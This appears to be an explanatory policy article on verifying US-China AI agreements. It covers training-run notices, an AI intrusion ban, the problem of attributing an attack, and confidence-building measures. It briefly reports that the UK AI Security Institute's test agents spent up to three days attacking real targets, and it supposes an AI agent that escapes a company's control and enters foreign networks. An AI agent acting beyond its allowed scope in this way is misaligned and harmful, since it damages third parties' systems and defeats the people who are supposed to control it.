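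The draft treaty's strongest inspection right, the challenge inspection, has a more basic flaw. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could each veto inspections of their own territory. A host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 inspections a year, but every inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single country can block a challenge inspection. A veto would still look suspicious, and the draft lets both governments keep gathering their own intelligence.

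Under the draft, an accused party would acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Penalties would start with measures such as closer monitoring and sanctions, and could include sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

The draft cannot rely on counting items when it deals with better training methods. It would ban much of the research that produces efficiency gains, to keep those gains from undermining the thresholds. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to keep track of, but officials could not tell from where researchers work what they are working out on paper.

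They also acknowledge that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI system than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would then only need to check that the chips were not drawing power, but the owner would lose the use of them.

### The training notice as a treaty clause

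A training notice would require much less of both sides, because they could keep training models of any size. The following clause builds on a case that Mark Daley worked through in War on the Rocks. Its numbers are illustrative.

Under a commitment to give notice of large training runs, a large training run would mean all the computation that produces or changes one model's weights, at any site and over any period, if the total exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. The total would include computation that generates training data for the model. Each party would list every site with more than 5,000 advanced chips. At least 30 days before a large training run starts, or before further training takes a model past the threshold, the party would report the sites, the chips' identifiers, the planned dates, and whether the total will exceed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At each listed site, an agreed program would compare the use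 of the chips with the declared work every day and report only discrepancies to a joint secretariat. Inspectors could visit any listed site at 24 hours' notice, count its chips and repeat randomly chosen parts of the work. Each party could also demand ten inspections a year at unlisted sites. Any of the following would prove a breach: records or repeated work that show a large training run without notice, an unlisted site with more than 5,000 advanced chips, or a refusal to let inspectors investigate a discrepancy.

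Suppose an American company plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The run takes about 58 days, so China learns of it at least 88 days before the model is finished. China does not learn the exact total, which would help it work out how efficient the company's methods are.

A party could try to hide a run at an unlisted site with 5,000 chips, but reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 579 days. Four such sites working together would need about 145 days, so the definition adds up computation at all sites. Monitors would still have to discover that the four were connected.

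The definition also needs a rule for low-precision arithmetic. Scher and colleagues count the number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

The daily comparison is the least certain part of the clause because it depends on the unfinished monitoring technology described earlier. Without that technology, the parties could still count chips and measure power, but they might discover a secret run only after it had ended. Daley writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a run after someone has trained and copied the model. He also wants graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access, so that governments can respond to a small breach without abandoning the agreement.

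### The intrusion ban and its missing inspection

Both governments have reason to want a ban on AI intrusions. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that American officials suspect entities in China could use advanced AI models to attack critical infrastructure in the United States, and that China's leaders have parallel fears about their own networks. A clause might begin like this:

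Under a ban on AI intrusion into critical infrastructure, neither party commits an AI intrusion or knowingly allows one from its territory. An AI intrusion is unauthorized entry into a network that runs the other party's electricity, water, hospitals or nuclear command, if an AI system carried out any step without a person's approval. Each party lists the networks that the ban protects and names an office to receive complaints. A party that discovers an intrusion sends the other its technical evidence, and the accused party replies within five days and lets inspectors examine [ ]. To establish a breach, the evidence must show that someone entered a protected network, that an AI system carried out a step without approval, and that the accused party ordered the intrusion or knowingly allowed it.

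The definition is workable, though lawyers would argue over borderline cases. The declaration is awkward because a list of the networks a country most wants to protect is also a list of targets. It also would not correspond to a missile declaration, since it would list the networks that might be attacked rather than the weapons.

The clause fails at the empty brackets in the third paragraph. Inspectors could examine the victim's computers, but they would see only the attack's effects there. The accused party's chips and model weights would look the same whether or not anyone had used them for an attack. Complete logs might settle the matter, but they would belong to an intelligence agency and would expose its other operations. An agency could also run the attack from ten chips in an undeclared office.

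Identifying the model used in an attack would not identify the attacker. According to MacCarthy, American officials feared that people in China would get access to *American* models and use them against the United States. Many Chinese models are open for anyone to download, so the use of one in an attack would prove little about who was behind it.

The standard of proof is even harder to meet because every element adds doubt. Suppose American investigators are 95 percent sure that someone entered a power company's network. If someone did, they are 70 percent sure that an AI system acted without approval, and if that is also true, 80 percent sure that the Chinese government was responsible. Their confidence that China broke the treaty is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 53 percent.

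Banning every intrusion, with or without AI, would remove one of the three elements and raise that figure to about 76 percent, if the 80 percent still applied. The INF Treaty simplified inspection in the same way by banning missiles regardless of warhead type. But a ban on all intrusions would also restrict human hackers, and governments that rely on them would probably refuse to sign.

A narrower clause could keep the parts the victim can observe. Each side would promise to answer a complaint within five days, preserve its records and stop any attack coming from its territory. The victim would know whether a reply arrived on time and whether the attack stopped, even if it never learned who started it.

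### Preparing for verification

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how broad AI governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" that another country can verify. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches.

On a natural reading of those labels, auditors and inspectors would count as oversight, cryptographic methods as proof, and secure chips or monitoring equipment as infrastructure. The training notice above could use all three. The intrusion ban would have to rely mostly on oversight, because an attacker can choose computers that have no monitoring equipment and produce no proofs.

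Shih and colleagues present their paper as support for dialogue. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and engagement with authorities and companies. Their position is much more cautious than the institute's draft treaty, but the two are compatible because a treaty with strict thresholds would need the same tested equipment.

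Other proposals describe what governments could build now. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) recommends special-purpose verification hardware in data centers, and a data center that both sides have verified, where checks can run without exposing private data. A 2026 report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, shared hardware for testing it, and a fully verifiable data center. It also recommends that American officials use their talks with China to prepare verification measures. Even without a treaty, companies could use some of these tools to protect their own systems.

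### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. After Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to War on the Rocks, China added in its account of the meeting that AI must stay under human control.

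Either government might also have little to report through the channel. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, points out that US federal law does not require AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents. The main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more power over its companies, but it has divided oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Even a capable agency can be slow to notice an incident, as the UK AI Security Institute was when its own test agents spent up to three days attacking real targets.

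In November 2026 the two leaders met again in China. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. The U.S. government broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The understanding is broader than the two countries' 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

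It is also vague. Without a text, the two governments may not agree whether an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends counts as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine. Even with such a definition, compliance would still not be easy to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

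The dialogue, the incident channel and the understanding on military decisions have no verification provisions. They specify no items to be counted, require no declarations and grant no right to inspect.

### The case for confidence-building measures

They make more sense as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps rivals take to reduce secrecy and the risk of an accidental clash. An article in War on the Rocks recommends judging the September agreement by this standard. As an example of the danger, it describes a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during American military operations against Iran.

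The Cold War provides several precedents. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. A 1972 agreement aimed to reduce the risk of crises between their navies. In 1987 they agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they extended the centers' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

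These measures can work without inspectors because they do not require either side to give up a weapon. The recipient may also be able to check what it is told. If an American company lost control of an AI agent and Washington told Beijing which Chinese networks the agent had entered, Chinese engineers could examine those networks themselves, though Beijing might still wonder whether Washington had listed them all.

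Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, makes a similar case for the dialogue. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and that each country will mostly make AI safer for its own reasons. Talks can still show whether the other side's officials have thought seriously about a danger, because it is hard to discuss testing in detail without having done any. He also wants the two countries to share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, even though some of that knowledge could help a rival build them. He argues that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States would probably want its adversaries to adopt it.

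Confidence-building measures are easy to abandon. Under an agreement called the Vienna Document, European and North American states share information about their armed forces, but Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop. Negotiating such measures can also become an end in itself, according to War on the Rocks. And an incident channel does not slow a government that has decided to race.

The training notice could start as a measure of this kind. Each government would voluntarily announce runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the other would compare the announcements with satellite images and newly released models. Meanwhile, engineers from both countries could test the monitoring equipment that a binding clause would need. Daley cites a nuclear precedent for doing the technical work first. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators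 later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley warns that the work on AI cannot take that long and suggests short rounds of testing, which each country could begin on its own.
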